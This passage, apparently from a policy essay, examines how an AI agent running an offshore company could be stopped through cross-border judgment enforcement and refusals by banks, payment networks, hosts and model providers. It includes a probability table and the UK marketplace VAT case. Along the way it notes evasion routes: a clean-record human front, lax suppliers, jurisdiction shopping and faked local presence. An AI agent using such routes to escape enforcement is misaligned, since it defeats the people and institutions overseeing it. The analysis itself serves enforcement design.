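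A company formed abroad still needs other countries to treat it as a company. Courts usually do so if it is valid where it was formed. EU member states generally have to accept companies from other member states, and a 1954 treaty requires Germany to accept American ones. But if a company is actually run from Germany and was formed in a country with no such agreement, German courts may treat it as a partnership and hold its owners personally liable. An American state can require a foreign company to register before it does regular local business, and can cancel the registration. A company that sells logos online might never need to register, because that may not count as local business.

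Moving a company to another jurisdiction is easier than enforcing a judgment there. American states must honour each other's final money judgments, but they don't have to collect each other's fines. Most states have adopted a uniform act for judgments from other countries, which covers awards of money but not taxes, fines or penalties. The foreign court must have had jurisdiction and followed a fair procedure. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, which binds the EU and Britain, also covers many court orders to do or stop doing something, but it expressly excludes judgments that dissolve companies. The United States signed it in 2022 but doesn't appear to have ratified it.

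So an American customer with a judgment for $12,000 has a fair chance of enforcing it against an agent's company abroad. An attorney general has a much smaller chance of enforcing a dissolution order and a civil penalty there, and would have to bring a new case in that country or persuade the firms that serve the company to drop it.

### How many refusals it takes

Such refusals are less effective when more firms could do the same job, because the founder needs only one to accept. If five banks decide independently and each refuses the founder 90% of the time, the chance that all five refuse is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If each refuses 99% of the time, the chance rises to 95%.

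An agent might need five services, such as company registration, banking, card payments, hosting and a model, each available from only one supplier, so that any one refusal would stop it. If each supplier refused 90% of the time, the agent would obtain all five services once in 100,000 attempts. Even if each refused only half the time, it would succeed once in 32 attempts.

Real agents are somewhere in between, because they need several services and can choose among suppliers of each. The table is based on five essential services and suppliers that decide independently. If a service has 20 suppliers and each refuses 90% of the time, there is a 12% chance that all of them refuse. The agent therefore has an 88% chance of finding a supplier for any one service and a 52% chance of finding suppliers for all five.

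| Suppliers of each service | Chance of stopping the agent if each refuses 90% of the time | If each refuses 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 48% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 3% | 99% |

Careful checks can make up for a large number of suppliers, but only if nearly all the suppliers make them. The result in the last row would not hold if even a handful of banks were lax, because people refused elsewhere would look for those banks.

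Banks' decisions are not independent in practice, because they buy identity checks from the same vendors and consult the same lists. If five banks copied one list exactly, they would all refuse the agent 90% of the time instead of 59%, which makes it easier to stop an agent that needs only one bank. But an agent fronted by someone with a clean record might then pass every check. For the five essential services, where one refusal is enough, the chance of stopping the agent could fall from over 99.9% to 90%.

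Shared lists also shut out many more innocent people completely than separate checks do. If five banks each wrongly refused 10% of honest applicants, independently, all five would refuse only one honest applicant in 100,000. If they all relied on one list with the same error rate, they would all refuse one in ten. Anyone who builds a shared list of banned operators should give people a quick way to appeal.

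The best real test of enforcing a rule through a supplier comes from British sales tax. Overseas sellers on online marketplaces had failed to charge it for years. Between 2016 and 2020 the tax office got new powers against them, and its 16 projects on online retail raised £87 million. The National Audit Office found that losses didn't fall much until January 2021, when the marketplaces became liable for the tax. The tax office estimates that it now collects at least £1.5 billion more a year, five times what it had predicted, though it thinks the growth of online shopping explains most of the amount above its prediction.

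A seller can replace its company in a day, but it can't easily replace a marketplace with millions of customers. The logo agent would also struggle to replace the card networks or the largest stablecoin issuers, though it could easily switch web hosts or state company registries. Some sellers responded to the British rule, which applied only to overseas businesses, by pretending to be British. In early 2024 the tax office wrote to 12,000 companies that it believed had no real presence in the country, and by May the vast majority hadn't sent any evidence of one.
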